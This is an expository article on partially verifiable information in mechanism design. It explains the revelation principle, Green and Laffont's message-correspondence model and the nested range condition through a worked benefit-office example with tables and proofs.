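# Partially Verifiable Information in Mechanism Design

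## What does ordinary mechanism design assume about what people can say?

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies how to make decisions when other people hold the relevant facts. For example, a town wants a bridge only if its residents value it enough, and a seller wants to know what a buyer is willing to pay. The people asked may gain by lying, so the theory works out which outcomes some set of rules could still achieve.

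Most mechanism design theory assumes that anyone can claim anything. Information is *partially verifiable* when a person cannot tell some of the lies she might like to tell, because what she can say or show depends on what is true of her. Green and Laffont's *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (1986) introduced this possibility into the theory by letting the messages available to an agent depend on her true characteristic.

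Ordinary mechanism design goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz. In 1960, he described a mechanism as a communication system in which participants send messages and a rule set beforehand assigns an outcome to every collection of messages, according to *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for that year's economics prize. Whether people would want to send honest messages became a central question only with a paper he published in 1972.

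### A benefit office and a claimant

Consider a benefit office that helps people who have trouble walking. It can lease a claimant an adapted car, pay her monthly cash, or turn her away. She knows how far she can walk, but the office does not. Suppose people who can walk less than 100 metres prefer the car to the cash, everyone else prefers the cash to the car, and everyone prefers either one to nothing.

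The office is the *principal*, the party who sets the rules, and the claimant is the *agent*, the party who holds private information. Her *type*, θ, is everything she privately knows, including her preferences and what she can say or show. Here a distance in metres is enough to describe it. The car, the cash and the refusal are the *outcomes*, and u(x, θ) is how much type θ likes outcome x. A *social choice function* f assigns an outcome to every type. The office wants the one that gives the car to every type below 100 and cash to the rest.

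It cannot apply f directly, since it does not observe θ, but it can design a *mechanism*. For a single agent, this consists of a set S of messages and a function g that turns each message into an outcome. Say the office prints a form that asks for the distance, and gives the car to anyone who writes a figure under 50 and cash to everyone else. Claimants know how the office works, and they all write half the true distance. Someone who can walk 80 metres writes 40 and gets the car, and someone who can walk 300 writes 150 and gets the cash. Nobody could do better with a different figure, so this is an *equilibrium*. With one agent, that means only that each type sends a message that is best for her. With several, each agent must do as well as she can on average, given her beliefs about what the others know and how they behave.

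A social choice function f is *implementable* if some mechanism has an equilibrium in which every type gets the outcome that f assigns to her. The office's form is such a mechanism, even though the claimants lie on it. A *direct* mechanism only asks the agent for her type, and it is *incentive compatible* if an honest answer is optimal for every type. The function f is *truthfully implementable* if an incentive-compatible direct mechanism produces it.

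A function f is implementable if some mechanism has at least one equilibrium that gives the desired outcome. A claimant who did not care whether she got the car or the cash could write either 60 or 40, and f would still count as implementable as long as one of her best answers led to the right result. *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2025) and *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design* (Bull and Watson, 2002) both define the word this way. The standard is lenient, since people might settle on a worse equilibrium of the same mechanism. *Full implementation* is the stricter requirement that every equilibrium give the desired outcome.

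### Why honest mechanisms are enough

Under the *revelation principle*, a direct mechanism can truthfully implement anything that any mechanism can implement. A researcher who wants to know what the office could achieve therefore does not need to consider forms with other questions, interviews, or several rounds of letters with each claimant. In the example, the office need only ask for the true distance, halve the figure itself, and apply the old cut-off of 50. A claimant who used to halve her figure has no reason to do so now, because the office does it for her.

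The general proof follows the same plan. Let the mechanism with messages S and outcome function g implement f, and write σ(θ) for the message that type θ sends in equilibrium, so that g(σ(θ)) = f(θ). Because σ(θ) is a best message for θ,

u(g(σ(θ)), θ) ≥ u(g(s), θ) for every message s in S.

Now ask the agent for her type and, if she reports θ′, give her g(σ(θ′)), which is f(θ′). An honest report brings her f(θ). A false report of θ′ brings her what she would have got in the old mechanism by sending σ(θ′). Since σ(θ′) is one of the messages in S, it can take the place of s in the inequality, and the result is

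u(f(θ), θ) ≥ u(f(θ′), θ) for all θ and θ′.

These inequalities are the *incentive constraints*. When they all hold, honesty is optimal, which completes the proof. Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), gives the intuition. An agent with a reason to lie to the new mechanism would already have had a reason to depart from her own strategy in the old one, and in equilibrium "nobody can gain by lying to himself". For K types there are K(K − 1) constraints, and checking them is much easier than examining every possible institution.

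The earliest version is in Gibbard's *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973). His main theorem was that if chance plays no part, only trivial voting systems guarantee every voter a *dominant* strategy, one that serves her at least as well as any other whatever the other voters do. To prove it, he separated the rules, which he called a game form, from the preferences of the people playing. In the lecture slides *Allan Gibbard*, Vlek writes the connection as v(P₁, …, Pₙ) = g(σ₁(P₁), …, σₙ(Pₙ)). The voting scheme v takes preferences as input and is the game form g with each voter's strategy σ plugged in, like g(σ(θ)) in the proof above.

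Several economists then independently extended the idea to equilibria in which a strategy need only be best on average. They included Holmström, Rosenthal, Harris and Townsend, Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979), and Myerson (1977), whose working paper *Incentive Compatability and the Bargaining Problem* reached a journal in 1979. *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, by Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin, also shows that moving to the direct mechanism can add equilibria that the original lacked. It gives a two-player example in which an added equilibrium leads to an unwanted outcome. The example depends on players who are indifferent between some outcomes. It doesn't contradict the principle as stated here, which guarantees an honest equilibrium but doesn't rule out others.

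### Where the proof needs every lie to be possible

The proof can substitute σ(θ′) for s only because type θ can send σ(θ′). If she can't, then σ(θ) being her best available message implies nothing about how she ranks f(θ) and f(θ′).

The benefit office example shows what can go wrong. Suppose every claimant prefers the car, and an examiner prevents them from understating a distance by more than half, so type θ can write any figure from θ/2 up to θ. The old form, with its cut-off at 50, still gives the office what it wants. Claimants who can walk less than 100 metres halve their figures and get the car, while a claimant who can walk 150 metres cannot go below 75 and gets the cash. Now suppose the office asks for true distances and does the halving itself, so that anyone who reports less than 100 gets the car. The claimant who can walk 150 metres then reports 75 and gets the car too. She could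 also write 75 on the old form, but she could not write 37.5, the figure that a person who can walk 75 metres would have written there.

The textbook model defines the messages an agent can send so that they do not depend on her type. *A Short Introduction to Mechanism Design* (Pommey 2024), for instance, defines a mechanism by giving each agent i a set of messages Mᵢ. This set can differ between agents but not between types of the same agent, so she can send the same messages whether she values the good highly or not at all.

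Strausz (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, finds that designers also assume every type can send every message when they deal with unwanted messages. The rules must assign an outcome even to a message that no type sends in equilibrium, and designers usually treat it like a message that some type does send. If every type can send every message, this creates no new temptation, because anyone who wanted that outcome could already have obtained it. If the available messages differ between types, someone who could not send the wanted message may be able to send the unwanted one and so obtain an outcome that the old rules denied her.

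### What free lies cost

Ordinary mechanism design gets people to reveal information by exploiting differences in what they want. The original car-or-cash form worked because the people the office wanted to give cars to were the people who wanted cars. Ben-Porath and colleagues trace this idea through the standard literature. In Spence's work on signalling, an action is more burdensome for some types than for others. In Crawford and Sobel's model of communication, different types want different responses. In auction and pricing theory, buyers differ in what they will pay.

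Without those differences, very little can be implemented. Suppose the office can only give or refuse a grant, every claimant prefers the grant, and the office can neither charge nor pay for answers. It would like to give the grant to people who cannot work and refuse everyone else. Suppose an implementable rule f refuses some type θ and gives the grant to another type θ′. By the revelation principle, f must satisfy the incentive constraints, one of which requires that θ like a refusal at least as much as a grant. This contradicts the assumption that every claimant prefers the grant, so f must give the grant either to everybody or to nobody.

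No amount of ingenuity in the questionnaire helps, because the argument covers every questionnaire. Drawing lots does not help either. With two outcomes a lottery is just a probability of getting the grant, every claimant wants that probability to be as high as possible, and it must therefore be the same for all of them. (With three or more outcomes lotteries can do something, since claimants who agree on the ranking may still differ in how much risk they would run to get the best one.)

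This situation is common. Ben-Porath and colleagues list a lawyer who wants a ruling for her client, a seller who wants the customer to buy, an entrepreneur who wants funding and an applicant who wants the job. Each wants the same thing whatever the facts are, so their assertions alone cannot be credible.

Even when tastes differ and money is available, the freedom to lie limits what a mechanism can achieve, as a small example in Myerson's lecture shows. A seller owns an object worth either $0 or $80 to him. A buyer values it at either $100 or $20. Each knows only his or her own value and thinks the other's two values are equally likely. Trade can benefit both unless the seller's value is $80 and the buyer's is $20. The obvious plan is to ask both for their values and, whenever the buyer's is higher, have them trade at the price halfway between the two.

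If a seller whose value is $0 is honest, he sells at $10 or at $50, for an expected profit of $30. If he claims that the object is worth $80 to him, he sells only to the eager buyer, but at $90, and his expected profit is $45. So he lies, and by the same arithmetic so does the buyer who values the object at $100. A mediator can remove this incentive only by making it less profitable to claim to be a reluctant trader, which requires letting some mutually beneficial trades fail. Among plans that treat the two sides alike, the best one lets an eager and a reluctant trader trade with probability 5/6 instead of 1. The buyer and seller then miss a mutually beneficial trade one time in twelve, and by the revelation principle no way of bargaining that treats them alike could avoid this loss.

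The whole problem comes from two lies: the eager seller's "it is worth $80 to me" and the eager buyer's "it is worth only $20 to me". If the eager traders could not tell these lies, the halfway price would work as it stands. The reluctant traders have no reason to lie, since posing as eager would only get them a trade at a loss.

### Claims and evidence

Economists call a message *cheap talk* when every type can send it at no cost. *Evidence* is a message or object that only some types can present, so presenting it rules out the others. In Strausz's example, a man with $10 in his pocket can claim to have $20, but he cannot take $20 out.

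What a piece of evidence proves depends on who else could have produced it. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe an agent who either can or cannot play the piano. If she can play, she can perform a classical sonata or bang on the keys at random. If she never learned, she can only bang. Performing the sonata therefore proves that she can play. Banging proves nothing because both types can do it, so an agent who cannot play has no way to prove it. Likewise, in their account, showing a deed to a house with one's name on it proves only that one has owned a house or obtained a forgery.

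Evidence can let the benefit office separate people who cannot work from those who can. Suppose that people who cannot work have a letter from a hospital and that others cannot get one. The office pays only claimants who show the letter. Every claimant still wants the grant, but the rule now separates them because a claimant without a letter cannot send the message that leads to payment. The rule separates them only as well as having a letter matches being in need. Someone who cannot work and has lost her letter is a different type from someone who still has it, and the office refuses her along with the people who were never entitled.

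Bull and Watson explain why the standard model cannot represent limits on what people can prove. It contains only a set of states of the world, a set of outcomes and the parties' preferences. Their example is an archaeologist who may or may not have found a rare coin. If he has it, he can show it to a court or hide it, since the court cannot search every place it might be. If he does not have it, he cannot show it. This constraint is neither a preference nor an outcome the court could order, so a model built only from the standard parts would let him send the same messages whether or not he had found the coin.

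## How does limiting reports change what can be achieved?

Green and Laffont write M(θ) for the set of reports that type θ can send. For the claimants who could understate a walking distance by at most half, M(θ) contains every figure from θ/2 to θ. *Jerry R. Green (1946-)*, a survey of Green's career by Dekel, Geanakoplos and Kominers, calls Green and Laffont's 1986 paper the first general model of hard evidence in mechanism design.

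### The 1986 model

Following Strausz's restatement of the model, let Θ be a finite set of types and X a finite set of outcomes. A report is the name of a type. The *message correspondence* M assigns to each type θ the set M(θ) of names she can report, which always includes her own. A mechanism is a function g that assigns an outcome to every name in Θ. The principal chooses g but cannot change M.

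The agent knows g and sends whichever available report brings her the best outcome. Call that report φ(θ):

φ(θ) maximises u(g(m), θ) over all m in M(θ).

If several reports tie, φ(θ) can be any of them. The definitions of success from ordinary mechanism design then carry over:

- f is *implementable* under M if some g gives g(φ(θ)) = f(θ) for every type θ.
- f is *truthfully implementable* under M if some g does so with φ(θ) = θ for every type θ.

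Truthful implementation leaves the principal no freedom in choosing g. If everyone reports her own name and gets the outcome that f assigns to her, g has to be f itself. So f is truthfully implementable exactly when

u(f(θ), θ) ≥ u(f(θ′), θ) for every θ′ in M(θ).

These are the usual incentive constraints, but only for the lies the agent can tell. When every type can report every name (*free reporting*), all the usual constraints apply.

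The agent can always report her true type, since θ is assumed to belong to M(θ), but she may be unable to prove it because other types may be able to send the same report. Reports prove nothing if M(θ) = Θ for every type, while the principal learns the type just by asking if M(θ) = {θ} for every type.

M has two common interpretations. In the first, a report comes with a demonstration that only certain types can give. Dekel and colleagues give the examples of a patient who can claim a medical condition only if she has evidence of it, and a worker who can claim a skill only if she can show it. The second concerns detection. *Probabilistic Verification in Mechanism Design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2019) describes a principal who always detects certain false reports and never detects others, with a punishment so heavy that nobody sends a report that will fail. *Mechanism Design* (Caragiannis, Elkind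 and colleagues, 2012) likewise explains "partial" as meaning that the principal can catch some lies but not all. In its voting example, a voter may get away with reporting a ranking that differs from her true one in a few places, but not with reporting the exact reverse.

On both readings, the agent knows for certain which reports will go through, so she never tells a lie that might fail. Ball and Kattwinkel object that medical tests, witnesses and pay stubs are not that reliable. This is a fair complaint about the applications, but it doesn't affect the logic of the model, which this certainty makes easier to follow.

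### A lie that the principal needs

Green and Laffont's example has three types and two outcomes. Strausz gives these numbers for it:

| | θ₁ | θ₂ | θ₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports she can send, M(θ) | θ₁, θ₂ | θ₂, θ₃ | θ₃ |
| Utility of x₁ | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Utility of x₂ | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| Outcome the principal wants, f(θ) | x₁ | x₂ | x₂ |

Suppose a benefit office can grant a claim (x₂) or refuse it (x₁). A claimant's condition is mild (θ₁), moderate (θ₂) or severe (θ₃). An examiner throws out any form that understates the condition or overstates it by more than one grade. Every claimant wants the grant, but the office wants to pay moderate and severe cases and refuse mild ones.

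Suppose the office tries an honest mechanism that pays anyone who writes "moderate" or "severe" and refuses anyone who writes "mild". A mild claimant who tells the truth is refused, which is worth 10 to her. If she writes "moderate", the examiner lets it through and she gets a grant worth 15. So she lies, and the office ends up paying everybody. An honest mechanism for f must give each report the outcome that f assigns to it, so there is no other honest mechanism to try, and f is not truthfully implementable.

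Now suppose the office pays only people who write "severe". In symbols, g(θ₁) = g(θ₂) = x₁ and g(θ₃) = x₂. Each type then does the following:

- θ₁ can write "mild" or "moderate". Both lead to a refusal, so she gets 10 whatever she does. Writing "severe" would bring her 15, but the examiner would throw out the form.
- θ₂ can write "moderate" and get 5, or "severe" and get 10. She writes "severe".
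- θ₃ can write only "severe", and she gets 15.

The outcomes are x₁, x₂ and x₂, as the office wanted, so f is implementable. This works only because the moderate claimants exaggerate, since the office would refuse them if they reported truthfully.

The office has no other way to do it within the model. It cannot attach the grant to "mild" or "moderate", because mild claimants can write either. It can attach the grant only to "severe", so a moderate claimant has to falsely report "severe" to get it.

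What a report proves depends on who can send it, not on its label. Only mild claimants can write "mild". Mild and moderate claimants can write "moderate", so that report proves that a condition is not severe. Moderate and severe claimants can write "severe", so that report proves that a condition is not mild, which is the proof the office needs to screen out mild cases. A moderate claimant who tells the truth proves only that her condition isn't severe, which doesn't help her or the office.

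Ball and Kattwinkel present the same example with one good that every type wants, and they explain it similarly. In this model, a report works like a test that some types can pass. If reports must be honest, each type must take the test named after her, regardless of which other types can pass it.

Even a simple limit on reports can violate Green and Laffont's *nested range condition*, under which honest mechanisms can achieve whatever any mechanism can. Dekel and colleagues mention the case in which each type can overstate only by a certain amount.

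### Counting all eight possibilities

The example is small enough to check every social choice function. With three types and two outcomes, there are 2³ = 8, one for each set of types that could get x₂.

Suppose a function assigns x₂ to some types and refuses it to the rest, who get x₁. Since everyone prefers x₂, any report that a refused type can send must lead to x₁, or she would use it to get x₂. All other reports can lead to x₂. So the function is implementable exactly when every type who should get x₂ has some report that no refused type can send. It is truthfully implementable exactly when no refused type can claim to be a type who should get x₂.

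Take the function that gives x₂ to θ₂ alone. The refused types are θ₁, who can send θ₁ and θ₂, and θ₃, who can send θ₃. Between them they can send everything, so θ₂ has no report of her own and the function fails. It fails too if only θ₃ should get x₂, because θ₂ can imitate her, and adding θ₁ to the group leaves that problem in place. If θ₁ alone should get x₂, the refused types can send θ₂ and θ₃ but not θ₁, so she gets it by telling the truth. The full list is:

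| Types that get x₂ | Free reporting | Honest reports under M | Any reports under M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | yes | yes |
| θ₁ | no | yes | yes |
| θ₂ | no | no | no |
| θ₃ | no | no | no |
| θ₁ and θ₂ | no | yes | yes |
| θ₁ and θ₃ | no | no | no |
| θ₂ and θ₃ | no | no | yes |
| All | yes | yes | yes |
| **Total** | **2** | **4** | **5** |

When every claimant wants the grant and can report anything, the principal can only treat them all alike, as explained earlier. Limiting what they can report lets the principal do better in two separate ways.

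The number rises from two to four because M makes some lies impossible. With three types, free reporting imposes six incentive constraints. M leaves only two: θ₁ must not gain by reporting θ₂, and θ₂ must not gain by reporting θ₃. The functions that give x₂ to θ₁ alone, or to θ₁ and θ₂, satisfy both. They violate only constraints that M removes, such as the requirement that θ₃ not gain by reporting θ₁.

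The rise from four to five occurs because θ₂ can still falsely claim to be θ₃ but θ₁ cannot, so the claim separates them. Under free reporting, a lie could never separate two types, because any type that wanted to could tell the same lie.

The first of these gains is worthless to the benefit office, since the two functions it adds pay mild claimants and refuse severe ones. These functions are easy to carry out honestly because people in this example can exaggerate but cannot understate, so nobody else can pass for mild. The function the office wants can be carried out only if some claimants lie.

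How much does the office lose if it insists on honesty anyway? Suppose the three conditions are equally common and the office counts its mistakes. The mechanism that pays on "severe" makes none. The best honest mechanism pays everyone and so gets one type in three wrong, and the office could have done that with no examiner at all. Lotteries do not change the answer. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the chances that the three types get the grant. Honesty requires p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ p₃, since otherwise someone would exaggerate. The expected number of mistakes among three claimants, one of each type, is

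p₁ + (1 − p₂) + (1 − p₃) = (p₁ − p₂) + (2 − p₃),

which is at least 1 because p₁ − p₂ cannot be negative and p₃ cannot exceed 1. So for this goal, the whole benefit of limiting reports depends on letting people lie.

In a variation from the published version of *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2025), the three types form a circle. Each type can report truthfully or pass as the next, so θ₁ can pass as θ₂, θ₂ as θ₃, and θ₃ as θ₁. The principal has a good that every type wants. An honest mechanism must treat each type at least as well as the type she can pass as, so it must treat all three the same. That leaves two functions, no more than under free reporting. If the principal accepts lies, she can also give the good to any two types and withhold it from the third. This brings the total to five again, but here all the gains come from accepting lies.

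In the circle, θ₂ also has no single best report, because the best one depends on which type the principal wants to exclude. To give the good to θ₁ and θ₂ but not θ₃, the principal must give it to whoever reports θ₂, so θ₂ tells the truth. To give it to θ₂ and θ₃ but not θ₁, the principal must give it to whoever reports θ₃, so θ₂ lies.

The revelation principle ordinarily guarantees that a function with no truthful implementation has no implementation at all, as Auletta, Penna and colleagues point out in *Alternatives to Truthfulness are Hard to Recognize*. Partial verification removes that guarantee, so a researcher who finds a violated incentive constraint must still check whether a non-truthful mechanism works. With two outcomes, there are eight mechanisms to try for three types and more than a billion for thirty.

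### Adding and removing boxes on the form

So far the office's form has had only one box for each type. In this example, a longer form would not let the office achieve more than five functions. Suppose the office adds questions that anyone can answer however she likes. If a type who is to be refused can write "moderate", then "moderate" must lead to a refusal whatever other answers come with it, since she could give those answers too. The test for each function is therefore unchanged. A shorter form does not help either, because the office can already make a box useless by attaching a refusal to it.

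Strausz shows that both changes can matter in other cases. To show this for the longer form, he adds a third outcome x₃ that every type likes exactly as much as x₂. For example, the benefit office might pay the grant by bank transfer or by cheque, and claimants would not mind which. The principal wants x₁ for θ₁, x₂ for θ₂ and x₃ for θ₃.

The principal can't give each type its intended outcome using a function of the report alone. θ₃ can only report θ₃, so that report must lead to x₃. Then θ₂ can get x₂ only by reporting θ₂, but θ₁ would also report θ₂. The principal can fix this by also asking for a word, a or b, which any type can say. The word doesn't prove the agent's type, but it lets her give different outcomes to types that make the same report. She gives x₂ for "θ₃ and a", x₃ for "θ₃ and b", and x₁ for everything else. Both θ₂ and θ₃ report θ₃. They are indifferent between x₂ and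 x₃, so it is optimal for θ₂ to say a and for θ₃ to say b. θ₁ still gets x₁.

Limiting reports matters when there is no outcome that everyone dislikes. Strausz keeps the same M but changes the preferences, so that θ₁ prefers x₂ while θ₂ and θ₃ prefer x₁. The principal wants to give each type the outcome it likes less, which again means x₁ for θ₁ and x₂ for the others. She can't do this if she allows the report θ₂, because both θ₁ and θ₂ can send it. Type θ₂ will send it if it leads to x₁, and type θ₁ will send it if it leads to x₂, so one of them always gets the outcome it prefers. If the principal disallows that report, θ₁ has to report θ₁ and the others have to report θ₃, so she can assign x₁ to the report θ₁ and x₂ to the report θ₃.

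The 1986 definition allows neither change, because g must assign an outcome to every type's name and can depend on nothing else. "Implementable" in that paper therefore means implementable with a mechanism of this form. This is narrower than the usual meaning in mechanism design, where the principal can choose any messages.

### Do tighter limits always help?

Removing a report from the form helped the principal in that last case, and the examiner helped the benefit office. These cases seem to suggest that the fewer lies people can tell, the more a principal can achieve. Ball and Kattwinkel's 2019 paper summarises Green and Laffont's lesson similarly, saying that verification relaxes the incentive constraints and so makes more functions implementable.

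If a principal can implement a function under free reporting, they can still implement it when reports are limited, as long as everyone can still tell the truth. By the revelation principle, any function that is implementable under free reporting can be implemented by a mechanism in which people report honestly. Removing some of the possible lies cannot make honesty less attractive, so the same mechanism still works.

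The argument also applies to any function that is truthfully implementable under some M. Shrinking M only removes incentive constraints, as long as each type can still report truthfully. The set of truthfully implementable functions therefore either grows or stays the same.

A function that depends on a lie may no longer be achievable when reports are limited further. Suppose the office's examiner starts asking everyone who writes "severe" for a scan, and only severe claimants have one. Moderate claimants can now write only "moderate", so M(θ₂) falls from {θ₂, θ₃} to {θ₂}. Mild claimants can still write "mild" or "moderate".

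Because the examiner now catches more lies, the office can no longer pay the moderate and severe cases while refusing the mild ones. Moderate claimants can no longer exaggerate by writing "severe", which used to distinguish them from mild claimants, who can now write anything a moderate claimant can. If the office pays only on "severe", it leaves out the moderate cases, but if it also pays on "moderate", it has to pay the mild ones too.

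The stricter rule also lets the office implement two functions that it could not before. It can pay severe cases alone, since nobody else can now write "severe", and it can pay mild and severe cases while refusing moderate ones. The office can no longer pay just the moderate and severe cases, but the other four functions that were implementable under the old M are truthfully implementable, so they survive. The total therefore rises from five to six, although a principal who wanted to pay the moderate and severe cases would still prefer the old rule.

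Under the test used for the eight functions, a type who should get x₂ needs a report that no refused type can send. Limiting reports can therefore help or hurt. Taking a report away from a refused type makes that report safe to reward. This happens in the two functions that the scan makes possible, where θ₂ is refused and can no longer pose as θ₃. But taking a report away from a type who should get x₂ may remove her only proof, as happens to θ₂ in the function that the scan makes impossible.

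The effect also depends on which lie the examiner stops. Suppose she doesn't restrict moderate claimants and instead prevents mild ones from writing "moderate", so that M(θ₁) = {θ₁} and M(θ₂) = {θ₂, θ₃}. All five of the original functions are still implementable, and the office can now also pay only the moderate cases. It can also reach its original goal with honest reports, by paying anyone who writes "moderate" or "severe".

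If a mechanism g implements f when each type θ sends the report φ(θ), it still does so under a tighter limit on reports, provided every type can still send her φ(θ). This is because a report that was best among the original options is still best after some of the others are removed. Honest mechanisms always meet this condition, since φ(θ) is the agent's own type, which she can always report. The office's mechanism fails it after the scan because θ₂'s equilibrium report was θ₃, which she can no longer send.

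If the examiner stops both lies, each claimant can report only her true type, and all eight functions become implementable. As the limits tighten, then, the office's original goal is impossible when anyone can write anything, possible when nobody can overstate by more than one grade, impossible again when the scan stops moderate claimants from writing "severe", and possible again when no one can lie.

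The office could sometimes avoid the loss. If the scan is its own requirement, the office can drop it and go back to letting moderate claimants exaggerate by one grade. A more capable examiner can't hurt a principal who decides how strictly to check, because she can always choose the old standard. Green and Laffont's principal can't choose how strict the checks are. For example, if a hospital stops writing letters that describe moderate claimants' conditions as severe, the office can't bring those letters back by changing its own rules.

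## When is it enough to ask for the truth?

Green and Laffont worked out exactly which message correspondences M preserve the revelation principle. Their nested range condition concerns only who can report what, so a researcher can check it without knowing anyone's preferences or the principal's goal.

### The condition

M satisfies the nested range condition if, for all types θ and θ′,

θ′ ∈ M(θ) implies M(θ′) ⊆ M(θ).

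So if θ can report θ′, then θ can also report everything that θ′ can report. Auletta and colleagues write the same condition with three types:

if θ₂ ∈ M(θ₁) and θ₃ ∈ M(θ₂), then θ₃ ∈ M(θ₁).

The two versions are equivalent because M(θ₂) ⊆ M(θ₁) means that every θ₃ in M(θ₂) is also in M(θ₁). The second version is the definition of a *transitive* relation, such as "is at least as tall as", so the nested range condition holds when "can report" is transitive.

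We can draw a dot for each type and an arrow from it to every other type that an agent of that type can report. Under the condition, if two arrows in a row lead from one type to another, a single arrow does too. The benefit office's three types violate the condition because there is an arrow from mild to moderate and one from moderate to severe, but none from mild to severe.

The condition holds when every type can report every other type, so the ordinary revelation principle is a special case of Green and Laffont's result. The condition also holds when each type can report only the truth. It is quick to check, since with thirty types there are only 24,360 ordered triples of different types to go through.

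### Why the condition is sufficient

If M satisfies the condition, every social choice function that is implementable under M is truthfully implementable under M. The proof changes the mechanism so that each type that used to lie gets the same outcome by reporting truthfully.

Suppose g implements f, and type θ's best report under g is φ(θ), which may be a lie. The principal now announces a new mechanism g*, which gives anyone who reports θ the outcome that θ used to obtain by sending φ(θ):

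g*(θ) = g(φ(θ)) = f(θ).

An honest report brings θ the same outcome as before. The remaining question is whether the new mechanism gives her a new reason to lie. Suppose she reports some θ′ in M(θ). She then gets g(φ(θ′)), the outcome that θ′ used to get. The report φ(θ′) belongs to M(θ′), because θ′ was able to send it, and by the condition M(θ′) is contained in M(θ). So θ could have sent φ(θ′) under the old mechanism. She did at least as well with φ(θ), which means that

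u(f(θ), θ) ≥ u(f(θ′), θ) for every θ′ in M(θ).

These are the incentive constraints for truthful implementation, so the proof is complete.

The ordinary proof assumes that every type can send every message. This proof requires only that θ can send the messages that the types she can pose as sent. It doesn't matter whether she could have copied any other type, because she cannot claim to be that type under the new mechanism.

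*Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2021) gives arrival times as a standard example. A person can pretend to have arrived later than she did, but not earlier. Suppose a clinic gives same-day appointments only to patients who check in at exactly ten o'clock. Patients who arrive at nine wait outside for an hour and then check in, while patients who arrive at eleven are too late. The clinic could instead let people check in when they arrive and give an appointment to everyone who does so by ten. Patients who arrive at nine would no longer wait, and those who arrive at eleven still could not get an appointment.

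When the principal only accepts or rejects people, and everyone wants to be accepted, there is a formula for the honest mechanism. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (2020) gives it for people who can withhold some of their data. In the notation used here, with 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, it is

g*(θ) = the largest value of g(m) over all m in M(θ).

The new mechanism accepts θ if at least one report available to her would have led the original mechanism to accept her. If θ can report θ′, the condition guarantees that every report available to θ′ is also available to θ. Her best result under the original mechanism was therefore at least as good as that of θ′, so she gains nothing by reporting θ′ under the new one.

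Applying this formula to the benefit office shows how the argument fails without the condition. The office's original mechanism paid only people who wrote "severe". The formula turns it into one that pays people who write "moderate" or "severe", and mild claimants then write "moderate". Applying the formula a second time would give a mechanism that pays everybody. Claimants would then have no reason to lie, but the office would no longer get the outcomes it wanted.

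The sufficiency proof also covers mechanisms outside the 1986 definition. When the condition holds, the principal gains nothing by adding a question that anyone can answer freely or by removing a box from the form, though such changes sometimes helped earlier. If θ can report θ′, then θ can also use any combination of allowed report and free answer available to θ′, so the principal can again replace that combination with an honest report. The same inequality follows whatever the outcomes are, including payments or lotteries.

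### Why the condition is necessary

If M violates the condition, the proof constructs preferences and a social choice function such that no truthful mechanism implements the function but another mechanism does.

Because M violates the condition, there are three types θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ such that θ₁ can report θ₂ and θ₂ can report θ₃, but θ₁ cannot report θ₃. These types must all be different. If θ₂ equaled θ₁ or θ₃, θ₁ could report θ₃, and θ₃ cannot equal θ₁ because every type can report itself.

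Suppose there are two outcomes, x₁ and x₂, and every type prefers x₂. The principal gives x₂ to anyone who reports θ₃ and x₁ to everyone else. Types θ₂ and θ₃ can report θ₃, so they do and get x₂, while θ₁ cannot and gets x₁. The social choice function f that assigns these outcomes is therefore implementable.

An honest mechanism for f must give each report the outcome that f assigns to it, so the report θ₂ must lead to x₂. But an agent of type θ₁ can report θ₂, and she prefers x₂ to the x₁ she gets for telling the truth, so she lies. This is the only honest mechanism for f, so f is not truthfully implementable.

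The benefit office is the smallest case of this construction, with only the three types it needs. The argument works with any number of additional types because f assigns each type an outcome based on whether it can report θ₃.

Zhang and colleagues use the same three-type chain to explain why the condition is necessary in classification problems, where all types prefer the same outcome. A researcher therefore can't avoid the condition by assuming simple preferences, because a failure can occur even with these shared preferences and only two outcomes.

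### How much goes wrong when it fails

If the theorem's condition holds, honest mechanisms are enough for all preferences and all social choice functions. If it fails, they fall short for some preferences and some function, but they may still be enough for the problem a particular principal faces. As Auletta and colleagues point out, a researcher therefore can't tell from the failure alone whether the function she cares about can be implemented only if agents lie.

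In the benefit office example, four of the five implementable functions were truthfully implementable even though M violates the condition. A change in one type's preferences is enough to make every implementable function truthfully implementable. Suppose mild claimants are still working and would have to stop if they took the grant, so they prefer a refusal. Moderate and severe claimants still prefer the grant, and everyone can send the same reports as before.

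The first case covers functions that refuse moderate claimants. These claimants can write "moderate" or "severe", so both reports must lead to a refusal. Severe claimants can write only "severe", so the office refuses them too. Mild claimants prefer a refusal and can get one by writing "moderate". The only implementable function of this kind therefore refuses everyone, and the office can carry it out with all claimants reporting truthfully.

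Four functions pay moderate claimants, because the office can pay or refuse each of the other two types. Honest mechanisms can implement all four. Moderate claimants already get what they want, severe claimants can only tell the truth, and mild claimants would gain nothing by writing "moderate" because it leads to the grant they don't want. So there are again five implementable functions, but this time all five are truthfully implementable, and the violation of the condition makes no difference.

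The condition also doesn't measure how much a principal can achieve. Once the examiner demanded scans, the only arrow left ran from mild to moderate. The condition then held and honest mechanisms were enough, but the office could not achieve its original goal.

### Sorting the limits people face

The three-type version of the condition makes practical cases easy to sort. The arrows in this table show who can pose as whom.

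| What a person can do | Three types to check | Does the condition hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim anything | Every arrow exists | yes |
| Claim anything except a false home region, which the principal can check | Arrows join all types within a region and none cross its border | yes |
| Hide possessions but not invent them | Deed, letter and coin → deed and letter → deed, and also directly from all three to the deed | yes |
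| Check in later than she arrived, but not earlier | 9:00 → 10:00 → 11:00, and also directly from 9:00 to 11:00 | yes |
| Understate a walking distance by at most 50 metres | 180 → 130 → 80, but not from 180 to 80 | no |
| Swap one pair of neighbours in a ranking of candidates | ABC → BAC → BCA, but not from ABC to BCA | no |
| Hide at most one possession | Deed, letter and coin → deed and letter → deed, but not directly from all three to the deed | no |

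The archaeologist with the rare coin belongs in the third row. More generally, suppose a person's type is the set of things she owns, and she can pose as anyone whose possessions are a subset of hers. A subset of a subset is a subset, so the condition always holds.

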